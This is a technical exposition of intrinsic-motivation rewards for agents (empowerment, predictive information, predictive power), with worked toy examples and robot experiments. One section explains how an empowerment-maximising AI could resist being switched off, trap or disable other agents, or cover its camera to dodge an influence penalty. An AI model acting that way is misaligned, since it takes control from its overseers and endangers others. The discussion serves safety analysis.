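The more successful reward, −D(qₜ‖q̄), leaves out the agent's uncertainty at each moment. Its success is a little puzzling because, in the example with eight cells, the agent that hides has a belief that never changes, so it earns zero, the highest possible value, however uncertain it is. The trained agents explored anyway, perhaps because their learned beliefs about unseen objects kept shifting, or perhaps because training never found the policy of hiding. The experiments show that agents can learn to take control under this reward, but not that taking control is the best policy.

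### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one quantity behind many particular drives. A bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee status and a person money, and each of these gives its owner more options. In the board game *Othello*, players do better on average when they have more moves available. Counting moves is too crude in general, however, since two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. So they defined empowerment as

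𝔈 = max I(Aₜⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where Aₜⁿ is a sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent senses after the last of them, and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions at random. On the four machines, with n = 1 and the best mix of actions, this gives:

| Machine | Entropy of the display | Entropy once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
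| Button | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Pattern, first three steps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern, afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kiefer describes the two entropies as variety and controllability. Empowerment is high only when the first entropy is high and the second is low, so static and monotony both score low. Suppose a machine flips a coin when the agent pulls a lever and otherwise leaves the display unchanged. The lever is then worth 0.32 bits of empowerment, which is less than the buttons are worth. An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore choose the buttons, while one rewarded for surprise would choose the lever.

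These figures cover only what the agent can do at the machine in front of it. If the agent can also walk between machines, and n is large enough for it to reach the buttons and press one, it has 1 bit of empowerment wherever it stands. Whether the reward differs between places can therefore depend on n.

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment depends on what the agent could do. An agent that presses 0 forever still has its full bit of empowerment at every step, although its display looks the same as the constant machine's. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes this as a strength, because the agent has a reason to act even when it has nothing new to learn. In the paper's simulated block world, agents with different bodies rebuilt their surroundings in recognisably different ways without being given a task.

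This is a weakness for exploration. An agent at the button machine has no reason to leave, and knowing the pattern on the next machine would not raise its empowerment. But it does have a reason to learn about its own controls. Suppose a coin flip has decided whether each button shows its own number or the other button's. Before the first press, the agent can't tell what either button will do, so its one-step empowerment, calculated from its own forecast, is zero. After one press it knows the wiring, and its empowerment is 1 bit. An agent that plans for future empowerment will therefore try the buttons, but it will stop investigating once learning more would not give it more influence.

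The influence that empowerment rewards also doesn't have to be useful. Klyubin and colleagues describe a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that it sees. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful, and provably sometimes favors a useless display.

### Influence without a purpose

Klyubin and colleagues used money and status to motivate empowerment, but these examples also show why it is a worrying goal for a capable AI system. People who work on AI safety fear that such a system would acquire resources and influence because these help with almost any goal. Rewarding empowerment would make influence the goal itself. An agent that has been switched off has zero empowerment because it can't affect anything it observes, so the agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its designers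 wanted it for.

Other people are a particular difficulty because they are hard to predict. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that dealing with an unpredictable agent lowers one's own empowerment, and that simulated agents that maximised empowerment learned to avoid collisions as a result. Avoiding the other agent is harmless enough, but restraining it would also make it more predictable. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots trained in one place on their low-entropy reward would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that without safeguards they might do the same to living things.

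The concern may be less general than it sounds. Empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the agent's sensor, so an agent with a one-bit display gains nothing from power beyond its two buttons. A short horizon n also excludes influence that takes a long time to build up. Both limits are weak for an agent with a camera and long plans. Experimental evidence for the concern is also thin. When Rhinehart and colleagues tested an existing empowerment method, its agents did not take control of their surroundings, and in two of the worlds they only looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than a random policy did. But that method estimated empowerment from a single image, so the result is little evidence about an agent that understands its influence over things it can't see.

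Some safety researchers have informally proposed subtracting empowerment from a task reward, so that the agent does its job while gaining as little influence as possible. But most jobs require influence. A robot that has to move boxes needs control over the boxes, and a general penalty would make it worse at moving them. The penalty could exempt the aspects of the world that the task involves, but then someone has to specify them.

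The penalty would also have the flaws of the measure. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can tell apart and bring about, regardless of how much those outcomes matter. If one of the two buttons also opened a floodgate upstream of a town, the machine would still give the agent 1 bit of empowerment. And because the definition includes only effects that the agent can sense, an agent could reduce its penalty by covering its camera while its actions still affected everyone else.

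## Predictive power: why it is low for both noise and monotony

A reward for surprise favours variety even if the agent can't predict any of it, and a reward for low surprise favours predictability even if nothing ever happens. Empowerment avoids both faults, but it depends on what the agent could do, so an agent isn't penalised for pressing one button forever. Predictive power is a closely related measure that depends on what the agent actually does and sees.

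It builds on an older quantity. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of observations:

I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

Predictive power is the entropy of a stream's future minus the entropy of that future given the past. The first entropy is high if the stream could continue in many ways, and the second is low if the past shows which way it will go. The flips of a fair coin are independent, so seeing past flips doesn't reduce the uncertainty about future ones, and predictive power is zero. It is also zero for a stream that never changes, because there was no uncertainty to reduce.

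For an agent that acts, Still replaces the past with the internal state s and the action a from which the agent predicts its future observations z. Predictive power is then

I({s,a}; z) = H(z) − H(z|s,a)

Predictive power is zero if the future is independent of the state and the action, and it reaches its maximum, H(z), if the two together determine the future. The internal state can't contain more information about the future than the history it summarises, and an agent with a poor memory can have little predictive power even in a very orderly world.

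Predictive power also equals the average of log₂ [P(z|s,a) / P(z)]. This is the surprise of an observer who knows only how often each outcome occurs, minus the surprise of the agent. An observation therefore contributes a lot to predictive power if it would surprise that observer but the agent expected it.

### The four machines once the agent knows them

Let z be the next symbol on the display. Suppose the agent has finished learning, so that at the pattern machine it knows the pattern and its current place in it. We compute the entropy H(z) from how often each symbol appears during a long stay at one machine. All figures are in bits.

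| Machine and behaviour | Entropy of the next symbol | Entropy once state and action are known | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Button, each pressed half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Button, 0 pressed nine times in ten | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Button, 0 pressed every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern, such as 011 | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |
| Pattern 000 or 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

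Six of the eight patterns contain one symbol twice and the other once, so they have the same entropy as the lopsided coin. With the pattern 011, an observer who knew only the frequencies would have 1.585 bits of surprise at each 0 and 0.585 bits at each 1, while the agent has no surprise at either symbol.

The button machine and the pattern machine get their scores in different ways, which the following identity separates:

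I({s,a}; z) = I(s; z) + I(a; z|s)

The first term measures what the agent can predict before it chooses an action, and the second measures what its choice adds. At the pattern machine, the first term accounts for the whole total, and empowerment is zero. At the button machine, the second term accounts for the whole total if the agent presses at random. If the agent instead alternates strictly between the buttons and remembers its last press, the bit moves to the first term and the total stays the same.

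The scores also depend on the agent's memory and on how far into the future z extends. An agent that remembers only the last symbol of 011011011 knows that a 1 follows each 0, but after a 1 it can only guess. Its predictive power is 0.252 bits, compared with 0.918 for an agent that remembers two symbols. If z covers the next two symbols, the pattern gives an agent with enough memory 1.585 bits, while random pressing still gives only 1 bit, because the agent knows its current press but not its next one. The button machine can score higher than the pattern again if the agent follows a routine such as 0, 0, 1, 1, which gives 2 bits. The designer's choice of how far z extends therefore affects which machine the agent prefers.

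The agent has nothing left to learn from the pattern machine after the third symbol, but the machine's predictive power stays at 0.918 bits per step for as long as the agent watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, a known pattern yields a total of 91.8 bits, whereas the surprise reward for an unknown one added up to 2.97. The predictive power of a known process therefore rewards experience that the agent has already mastered, provided that the experience varies, and doesn't measure learning.

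Learning can still be worthwhile for the reward it brings later. During the first three symbols of an unknown pattern, the agent's memory doesn't help it predict the next symbol, so its predictive power is zero. Afterwards it can expect 0.689 bits per step, an average lowered by the two of the eight possible patterns that are constant. This makes an unknown pattern better than the coin machine, but an agent that can reach the button machine gets 1 bit per step there and has no reason to investigate the pattern. A designer who wants to reward learning itself needs to base the reward on how much the agent's predictions improve.

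### Streams with unknown rules

If the agent doesn't yet know the rules, predictive information can grow as it observes more. Let I(N) be the information that the first N observations carry about everything that follows. For a pattern machine with an unknown pattern, I(N) is 1 bit after one symbol, 2 after two and 3 after three, then stays at 3. It grows only while the agent has something to learn. Bialek and colleagues show that this holds in general. They define a learning curve as the number of extra bits needed to describe the next observation after seeing only N observations instead of infinitely many, and this equals the rate at which I(N) grows.

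Their derivation starts from the total entropy of N observations, which they split into two parts:

S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N)

S₀ is the entropy per observation that remains after unlimited experience, and S₁(N) is the part of the total entropy that grows more slowly than the number of observations, N. Subtracting the joint entropy of past and future from the sum of their separate entropies cancels the S₀ terms, so the information that N past observations give about the whole future is S₁(N). A noisier source has a larger S₀, but this adds nothing to its predictive information.

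They illustrated the point with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down and tending to align with others. In the first chain, only neighbours interacted, always with the same strength. In the second, the strength changed to a new random value every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins interacted too, so there were many strengths to learn. The total entropy grew in proportion to length in all three chains, but S₁ stayed constant in the first, grew logarithmically in the second, and grew as a power of the length in the third.

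The logarithm appears whenever someone learns a fixed number of unknown parameters. For K parameters,

I(N) ≈ (K/2) log₂ N

up to terms that stop growing. The reason is that the error in estimating a parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Four times as much data halves the error, and halving the error of one parameter takes 1 more bit. For a coin with an unknown bias, K is 1, and the formula gives 3.3 bits after 100 flips and 6.6 after 10,000.

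Predictive information is arguably a better measure than entropy of how much there is to learn. There is more to learn in an environment with a hundred unknown parameters than in one with two, and adding noise to either doesn't change that. Even so, an agent may never predict such an environment well. Someone who has watched 10,000 flips of a nearly fair coin has taken in almost 10,000 bits, but fewer than ten of those bits help predict future flips, and the next flip is nearly as uncertain as the first. Bialek and colleagues prove that the share of the data that helps with prediction always falls towards zero as the stream gets longer.

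The formula also requires that the K parameters not be redundant, that N be large compared with the capacity of the model class, and that no long-range correlations remain once the parameters are known. If such correlations remain, they can add their own logarithmic term, which the measure cannot distinguish from the effect of unknown parameters. Logarithmic growth therefore does not prove that there is a hidden rule to discover. The calculation also assumes a perfect learner that watches passively, whereas a real agent may be unable to extract the information, and its actions affect what it sees.

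### A sensor with one adjustable number

For a robot, observations are usually continuous. The simplest such case is a sensor whose reading s changes according to

s′ = cs + noise

where c determines how much of the current reading carries over to the next. In a robot, c depends partly on the controller, because the controller responds to the reading and its response affects the next one. Let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ², and let c lie between −1 and 1. In the long run, the variance v of the readings satisfies v = c²v + σ², so v = σ²/(1 − c²). The entropy of a Gaussian variable is ½ ln(2πe × variance). Subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the readings gives

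I(s; s′) = ½ ln(v/σ²) = −½ ln(1 − c²)

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Because the next reading depends on the past only through the current one, this is also the predictive information of the whole stream. At c = 0 the readings are pure noise and the value is 0. It is 0.14 nats at c = 0.5, 0.83 at c = 0.9 and 1.96 at c = 0.99. The sign of c makes no difference, so a reading that flips back and forth scores as well as one that drifts.

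As c approaches 1, predictive information grows without limit, because the readings vary more widely while the error in predicting the next one stays the same size. A controller that maximises predictive information will therefore push a linear system towards instability. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, note that such a system eventually diverges, at which point its predictive information is no longer well defined. The physical limits of real motors prevent this divergence.

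The score doesn't depend on the size of the noise, because doubling the noise also doubles the swings of the reading and leaves their ratio unchanged. This conveniently makes the reward independent of the sensor's units. But it also means that at c = 0.9 an imperceptible tremor scores 0.83 nats, the same as a violent swing. With no noise at all, the reading would settle at zero and the score would be zero. In practice, the sensor's resolution determines which fluctuations count.

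### Chains of robots

The robot experiments used the one-step version of predictive information:

I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ)

where Sₜ is the sensor reading at step t. It is much easier to estimate than the information between the entire past and the entire future, but it can be far lower. It also leaves out the action. An agent that pressed the two buttons at random would score 0 on it, although its predictive power is 1 bit. To score on the one-step measure, the agent has to behave in a way that its readings alone can predict.

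An early experiment used a two-wheeled robot in a rectangular arena with obstacles. The mutual information between its past and future sensor readings was highest when its behaviour was both exploratory and sensitive to the surroundings. This suggested that the measure could serve as a goal for the robot, not only as a description of its behaviour.

In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) simulated chains of one, three or five two-wheeled robots. Each robot was 10 cm across, and the arena was an empty square with 8-metre sides. Some chains had one controller per robot and others had one per wheel. A controller could sense only the speed of its own wheel or wheels, in four coarse levels, and could set only the speed it wanted. Controllers could communicate only through the physical joints between the robots. Each controller adjusted its policy ten times a second,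 for a million steps, in the direction that increased its own predictive information.

Predictive information rose in all six set-ups. To compare them, the researchers recalculated it for each robot from the recorded wheel speeds, using finer steps:

| Robots in the chain | One controller per robot (bits) | One controller per wheel (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

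They also divided the arena into 400 patches and recorded how evenly the middle robot visited them. Every set-up eventually covered the whole arena. The chain of five robots with ten controllers was the quickest to explore well, followed by the chain of three with six. The single robot with a controller per wheel took much longer to match these chains, although it had the highest predictive information. For a given chain length, higher predictive information went with better exploration, but it did not predict which chain length would explore best.

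The chains' success seems to be due largely to mechanics. A chain moves only if most of its robots push the same way. In the chain of three with six controllers, each controller kept its direction with probability of about 0.6 per step. Zahedi and colleagues estimated that reversing the chain required four controllers to switch together, which has a probability of about 0.4⁴, or less than 3%. So the chain travelled a long way before it turned. Since all the robots learned by the same rule, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the exploration came from the rule and how much from the joints.

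The single robot got much of its high score by alternating its wheels at every step between a fast and a slightly slower speed, only occasionally changing their direction. This worked because a wheel could not reach a very different speed within a tenth of a second, so the controller could predict what its command would do. Each wheel's controller reached 1.80 of a possible 2 bits, and about 1 of those bits came from the alternation. The alternation is varied and predictable, as the formula requires, but most people wouldn't call it exploring.

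A single controller for both wheels could have reproduced any behaviour of two separate controllers, but it reached only 1.66 of a possible 4 bits of predictive information. Changing the learning rate didn't help. When training started from a combination of the two separate controllers' policies, the single controller kept that behaviour, and its predictive information was twice that of one wheel's controller. The earlier training had therefore settled in a local optimum.

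### A robot that keeps changing

Estimating the entropy of a sensor requires a stable distribution of readings, which a robot that keeps changing its behaviour doesn't have. Martius and colleagues therefore defined a time-local version of the measure. It treats the reading τ steps ago as fixed and asks how much the last reading tells about the current one, given that starting point:

I(Sₜ; Sₜ₋₁ | Sₜ₋τ = sₜ₋τ)

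With τ = 1 this is zero, because the last reading is the fixed starting point. With τ = 2, it is ½ ln(1 + c²) for the linear sensor, which is 0.30 nats at c = 0.9 and 0.35 at c = 1, so the short window removes the divergence. Longer windows add c⁴, c⁶ and so on inside the logarithm, and the result approaches −½ ln(1 − c²).

For small Gaussian errors, the time-local measure is a term for the spread of the readings minus a term for the size of the prediction errors. The rule they derived from it drops the error term, on the assumption that this term doesn't depend on the controller's parameters. They justify this by the simplicity of their controllers, which tend to produce predictable movement anyway. The rule therefore increases variety directly, by amplifying small deviations, and relies on the body and the controller to keep movement predictable. Its success is only indirect evidence for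 the trade-off between variety and predictability.

In a simulation of a single neuron, feedback makes the neuron settle in one of two stable states. The rule weakens whichever state the neuron is in until that state disappears and the neuron jumps to the other one. The process then starts again, so the neuron never reaches a final behaviour. Martius and colleagues prefer to call this "exploration dynamics" because "actually nothing is learnt".

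They then tested the rule on two simulated bodies. The Armband is a flexible loop with 18 motorised joints, each with its own one-neuron controller that senses only that joint. With fixed parameters, it hardly moved. With fast enough updates, the joints began to move in coordination, and the Armband rolled along, climbed over obstacles and turned back at walls. It stopped when the researchers switched the updates off and started again when they switched them back on. This is fairly strong evidence that the continual change in the controllers, and not just the shape of the body, caused the movement.

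The other body was a humanoid with 17 joints under one controller, which sensed only the joint angles. The researchers put it on flat ground, on an elastic rope, on a high bar and in a narrow pit. In each place they ran it from three slightly different starting poses, for 40 simulated minutes each time. When they grouped the runs by the similarity of the controllers' parameters, runs from the same place ended up together. The surroundings had shaped the controller, even though it had no direct information about where it was.

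To measure variety, they cut the recordings from the rope into pieces and counted the independent directions of movement needed to account for 95% of the variation in each piece. Short pieces needed few directions, and longer pieces needed more. Coordinated movements appeared, gave way to others and sometimes came back. They conclude that the rule produces more complex behaviour than any fixed controller, but they compared it with a controller whose updates they had turned off. The evidence also concerns the variety of the movements more than their predictability, and the rule increases variety directly.

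These results come from simulations with simple controllers and sensors that measure the robot's own joints. *Self-Exploration of the Stumpy Robot with Predictive Information Maximization*, by Martius, Jahn and colleagues, describes the first use of the algorithm on a real robot, whose sensors were very noisy.

### Adding predictive information to a task

One hope behind this work was that a robot would learn tasks faster after exploring its own regular movements. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, tested the simplest way of doing this, adding predictive information to the task reward. They used three different kinds of task, including walking with six legs and swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart.

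The researchers chose the pole because the task reward conflicts with the added reward for predictive information. The task reward was positive only while the pole was within 5 degrees of upright, so a successful controller holds it almost still. A pole that stays still gives a nearly constant reading, which has nearly zero entropy and so nearly zero predictive information. The controller therefore receives less of the added reward as it gets better at the task.

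They concluded that adding the two rewards is generally not advisable with the learning method they used, which runs whole episodes before adjusting the controller. Adding them greatly sped up learning only on hard tasks, but it also lowered the robot's final performance on those tasks.

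## How exploration and control both follow from maximising predictive power

Predictive power is calculated for a whole way of behaving, but an agent chooses one action at a time, so it needs to know how much each action adds. In a 2009 physics paper, Still derived this contribution, which has two parts. One favours actions with unusual results, which is a kind of exploration. The other favours actions whose results the agent's internal state predicts, which Still relates to control. Both parts follow from the single aim of predicting as much as possible, so the agent gets no separate bonus for either.

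### A price on complexity

An agent could predict best by storing its entire history and reacting differently to every detail of it. Still therefore puts a price on complexity. The agent picks a rule P(s|h) for summarising its history h in an internal state s, and a policy P(a|h), so as to maximise

I({s,a}; z) − λ I(s; h) − μ I(a; h)

where z is the future observations. The first term is predictive power. I(s;h) is how many bits about the history the internal state keeps, and I(a;h) is how many bits about the history the choice of action depends on. The designer sets the two prices, λ and μ, separately. For example, robots that send each other their internal states over a slow link need compact states, but each can still afford an elaborate policy.

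The penalty μ applies to dependence on the past, not to randomness. On the button machine, an agent that tosses a coin to pick a button and an agent that strictly alternates both have 1 bit of predictive power. The coin-tosser ignores its history and incurs no penalty, while the alternating agent has to take its last press into account and incurs a penalty of μ. An agent that always presses 0 also incurs no penalty, but it has no predictive power. So for any μ above zero, tossing a coin is the best of the three.

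### From the objective to a single action

Suppose the agent slightly raises the probability of taking action a after history h. Leaving aside amounts that are the same for every action, predictive power then rises in proportion to the average of log₂ [P(z|s,a) / P(z)] over the futures that actually follow h and a. Still splits this into two parts by comparing each of the two forecasts with the best possible one, P(z|h,a), which uses the whole history:

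value(a,h) = D(P(z|h,a) ‖ P(z)) − average over s of D(P(z|h,a) ‖ P(z|s,a))

As before, D(P‖Q) is the extra surprise from forecasting with Q when P is the true distribution. The first divergence measures how much the results of this action differ from the average future. The second measures how badly the internal state forecasts those results.

Making the action more likely after h also makes the policy more complex, at a rate of log₂ [P(a|h) / P(a)], where P(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall. At the best policy, the agent can't gain by shifting probability from one action to another. The value minus μ times this logarithm must therefore be the same for every action it uses, which gives

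P(a|h) = P(a) × 2^(value(a,h)/μ) / Z(h)

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Still uses natural logarithms, so the 2 becomes e.) Physicists use a formula of this form for the energy of particles, with temperature in the place of μ. Suppose two actions are equally common overall and one is worth 1 bit more than the other after some history. At μ = 1 the agent takes the better one two times in three. At μ = 0.1 it does so about 999 times in 1,000, and at μ = 10 only 52% of the time.

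The formula doesn't give the policy directly, because the values depend on P(z) and P(a), which depend on the policy. The agent has to start with a guessed policy, work out the resulting P(z) and P(a), recompute the policy from them, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

A matching formula gives the best internal states. A state suits a history if its forecasts are close to what follows that history under the agent's policy. When λ is close to zero and the number of states is unlimited, the agent treats two histories alike only if they lead to the same futures. Whether they do depends on how the agent acts. For example, an agent that never presses a certain button does not need to remember that someone wired it backwards.

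### What each part rewards

If the agent at the button machine presses 0 nine times in ten, the display also shows 0 nine times in ten. Pressing 0 is then worth log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits and pressing 1 is worth 3.32 bits. The agent therefore presses 1 more often until it uses both buttons equally, when each press is worth 1 bit.

The internal state has made no difference so far, because the action alone determines the result. Suppose the machine has a third button, which repeats the symbol from two steps ago, and the internal state keeps no record of that symbol. If 0 and 1 are equally common, the result differs from the average by 1 bit, just as with the other buttons. But if the agent presses the third button equally often whether that symbol was 0 or 1, the internal state predicts the result no better than chance, so the second divergence is also 1 bit and the button has no value. The agent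 will prefer the other two buttons, whose results it can predict. With a better memory, it would value all three equally. The policy can also make up for a poor memory. If the agent presses the third button only when the symbol two steps ago was 0, it can predict the result from the press itself, though the policy then depends on the history and incurs a larger penalty.

Control in this sense means that results agree with the internal state's forecast, whether or not the agent influences them. At the coin machine, a forecast of equal chances is correct, so the second divergence is zero even though no action has any effect. The agent stays away from the coin because of the first divergence. If both symbols are equally common overall, a fair flip doesn't differ from the average, so it is worth nothing.

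Averaged over all histories and actions, the first divergence is the information that the full history and the action carry about the future. The second averages to the part of that information that the internal state has lost, so subtracting it from the first average gives the predictive power.

### Exploration without randomness

Reinforcement learning programs often explore by acting randomly. In Boltzmann exploration, a common method, the agent takes actions with higher expected reward more often, and a temperature parameter sets how much more often. When the temperature reaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward and stops exploring.

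Under Still's formula, the agent also becomes deterministic as μ falls to zero, and takes the action with the highest value. That value still includes the divergence from the average future, so the agent continues to prefer unusual results. A fixed rule can satisfy this preference because predictive power depends on how varied the futures are across all the agent's histories, and the rule can respond differently to different histories. For example, the agent that strictly alternates between the buttons is deterministic, but its display has a full bit of entropy.

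The formula doesn't always determine which deterministic rule to follow. Once both symbols are equally common, both buttons are worth 1 bit after every history, and alternating is exactly as good as any other way of pressing them equally often.

### Adding a task reward

Still and Precup applied the theory to the standard setting of reinforcement learning, where the agent observes the full state x of the world and the next state x′ depends only on x and the action. They added a task reward and maximised

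I({x,a}; x′) + αV − μ I(a; x)

where V is the expected discounted task reward and α is its weight. (They write λ for the price that the earlier paper calls μ.) The best policy has the same form as before:

P(a|x) = P(a) × 2^([D(P(x′|x,a) ‖ P(x′)) + αQ(x,a)]/μ) / Z(x)

Here Q(x,a) is the total task reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state x. They suggest that if the reward is energy, a robot could set α from its battery charge, so that α would measure how much it needs energy. Without the divergence, the formula is Boltzmann exploration with an extra factor P(a), which discourages the agent from using more actions than it needs.

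The second divergence has disappeared because the agent sees everything that bears on the next state, so its forecasts lose nothing. Still and Precup describe the divergence that remains as a drive towards exploration. It also contains control in another sense, which becomes visible when one expands it:

D(P(x′|x,a) ‖ P(x′)) = Σ P(x′|x,a) log₂ [1/P(x′)] − Σ P(x′|x,a) log₂ [1/P(x′|x,a)]

The first sum is large when the action leads to states that are rare overall. The second measures the noise in the action's result. If two actions lead to equally rare states, the agent prefers the more reliable one. So an agent with an imperfect memory seeks results that match its forecasts, and an agent that sees the full state seeks results with little noise.

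On the button machine, the effect of α is easy to work out. Suppose that showing 0 earns a task reward, and that after multiplying by α it is worth 3 bits. The agent settles where the two buttons have equal value:

log₂ [1/P(0)] + 3 = log₂ [1/P(1)]

This makes P(0) eight times P(1), so the agent presses the unrewarded button one time in nine. If the reward is worth only 1 bit, it presses the unrewarded button one time in three. It does this even though it can already predict exactly what the button does, and this kind of exploration doesn't fade with experience unless the designer raises α.

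### A dial that sets the chance of switching

Still and Precup worked through two small examples without a task reward. In the first, the world has two states, and the action is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the probability of switching to the other state. At 0 the agent always stays, at 1 it always switches, and at ½ it is equally likely to do either.

If both states are equally common, an action's contribution to predictive power is 1 bit minus the entropy of its result. This is the full bit for settings of 0 and 1, 0.53 bits for 0.1, and zero for ½. The best policy therefore uses only 0 and 1. If it uses them equally often, its predictive power is 1 bit, the maximum for a world with two states.

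An agent that picks its setting uniformly between 0 and 1 also spends half its time in each state. But its results contain 0.721 bits of noise on average, which leaves only 0.279 bits of predictive power. Both agents act randomly, but the better one chooses only among actions whose results are certain. Still and Precup call its policy "clever random".

### One reliable state and one random one

The second example is the world with the actions STAY and FLIP, which they used to check that their objective would not keep an agent in the reliable state forever. The reliable state is state 0, and the random one is state 1.

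Let p be the probability that the agent chooses STAY in state 0, and w the share of its time that it spends there. The agent is in state 0 at the next step if it was there and stayed, or if it was in state 1 and the coin sent it back. In the long run, then,

w = pw + ½(1 − w)

which gives w = 1/(3 − 2p). The next state has the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability w. The noise is zero in state 0 and 1 bit in state 1, so it averages 1 − w.

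| Probability of STAY in state 0 | Share of time in state 0 | Entropy of the next state | Average noise | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always FLIP) | 1/3 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.918 | 0.333 | 0.585 |
| 9/10 | 5/6 | 0.650 | 0.167 | 0.483 |
| 1 (always STAY) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive power is highest at p = ¾, where it is log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.585 bits. Compared with an even split, the agent loses 0.082 bits of variety but avoids 0.167 bits of noise. The objective passes the check because an agent that never leaves state 0 scores zero. The paper gives the maximum as about 5/4 bits, which must be a mistake, because the next state has only two possible values and can't carry more than 1 bit.

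The best policy in this table is random, but exploration doesn't need randomness, because an agent with some memory can do equally well without it. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state has to use either the first row or the last, so it can reach only 0.252 bits. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) note in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that objectives based on how often an agent visits each state may have no deterministic best policy. But an agent that remembers its recent choices can flip on every fourth decision in state 0 and stay on the others, which gives the same long-run frequencies as p = ¾ and therefore the same predictive power.

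### Why the agent has to look further ahead

The table compares policies by their long-run results, but the formula for the best policy gives a different answer because it holds the share of time in each state fixed and changes the action at only one step. With an even split, both states are equally common, so STAY and FLIP are each worth 1 bit in state 0 and the agent has no reason to change. If the agent starts at p = ¾, state 0 is twice as common as state 1, so STAY is worth log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits and FLIP is worth log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The formula therefore favours FLIP and moves the agent back towards the even split. Still and Precup conclude that an agent starting at the even split eventually reaches ¾, but their one-step rule would keep it at the even split.

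What the rule misses is that FLIP takes the agent to a place where its next result will be noise. At p = ¾, the agent's next step is worth 0.835 bits on average if it is in state 0 and only 0.085 bits if it is in state 1, a difference of 0.75. An agent in state 0 is also more likely to be there one step later, by ¾ − ½ = ¼. Its total advantage L over an agent in state 1 therefore satisfies

L = 0.75 + L/4

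so L is 1 bit. Once the agent subtracts this from the value of FLIP, both actions are worth 0.585 bits, and ¾ is a resting point. At the even split, the same correction makes STAY the better action by 1 bit, so the agent moves towards ¾ as it should.

The formula includes task reward from every later step, through Q, but the divergence from only the next step. To correct this, we can add up the divergence over later steps too, and recompute it whenever the policy changes. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general method like this for objectives that depend non-linearly on long-run frequencies. At each policy, they take the derivative of the objective with respect to the frequency of each state and action, and use it as an ordinary reward for the next small update. For predictive power, this derivative is the same divergence, apart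 from a constant. Many current algorithms already improve a policy in small steps and can use such a reward. Milosevic and Scherf point out that Q-learning, which estimates the best achievable reward directly, doesn't work without changes.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that choosing a policy in a fully observed world is generally not a convex problem, but becomes one when the unknowns are the long-run frequencies of states and actions. Predictive power is a concave function of those frequencies, so if μ is zero and the agent knows the dynamics, any local maximum is also the best overall. This guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, because the frequencies depend on a network's parameters in a complicated way.

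Still acknowledged that the theory covers only one intervention, which may be a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance, and left the planning of successive interventions for later. Experiments with a related reward suggest that such planning can matter a great deal. In *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration*, Loxley and Sommer (2025) rewarded agents for how much an action should improve their model of the world. They used a world with two states, where one action moves the agent permanently from the first state to the second. An agent that considered only the next step took that action at once, could never study the first state again, and learned less than an agent acting at random. An agent that looked ahead studied the first state for six of its 20 steps before moving on.

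They then added 98 more states and tested each agent's finished model on leaving the first state with the smallest penalty. One action has a penalty of 2 and works immediately, while the other has a penalty of 1 each time and never works. Only the model of the agent that looked ahead led to the right choice, for a total penalty of 2. The models from the other three exploration methods led to a discounted penalty of 100.

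### One agent or many

Predictive power depends on P(x′), the average distribution over next states, and can differ depending on whether the average is taken across a group of agents or over one agent's lifetime. In the world with the dial, suppose a large group of agents never switch, with half of them in each state. Across the group, the next state has 1 bit of entropy, and each agent's own next state is certain, so predictive power is at its maximum of 1 bit even though each agent sees the same state forever. If each agent instead averages over its own lifetime, its predictive power is zero. An agent that always switches gets 1 bit with either average.

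Still and Precup noticed that when both states are equally common, any policy that switches with the same probability in both reaches the maximum, including one that never switches. They single out the policy that chooses evenly, because the two actions have equal value under all the tied policies and their rule assigns equal probabilities to actions of equal value. But when μ is above zero, the formula also multiplies each action's weight by P(a), how often the agent already takes it. If an agent never switches, this factor is zero for switching, so the agent will continue not to switch. Maximising predictive power measured across a group can therefore leave each member stuck in one state, much like an agent that stays in a dark room.

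Santos and colleagues showed that this problem is general. When an objective is a non-linear function of frequencies, scoring the average frequencies of many runs can give a different result from averaging the scores of single runs. Their counterexample is an agent that chooses once between two states and can never leave the one it picks. If it chooses at random, its average frequencies are split between the two states, but each run stays in one. For discounted objectives, they proved a lower bound on the gap between the two scores, and this bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

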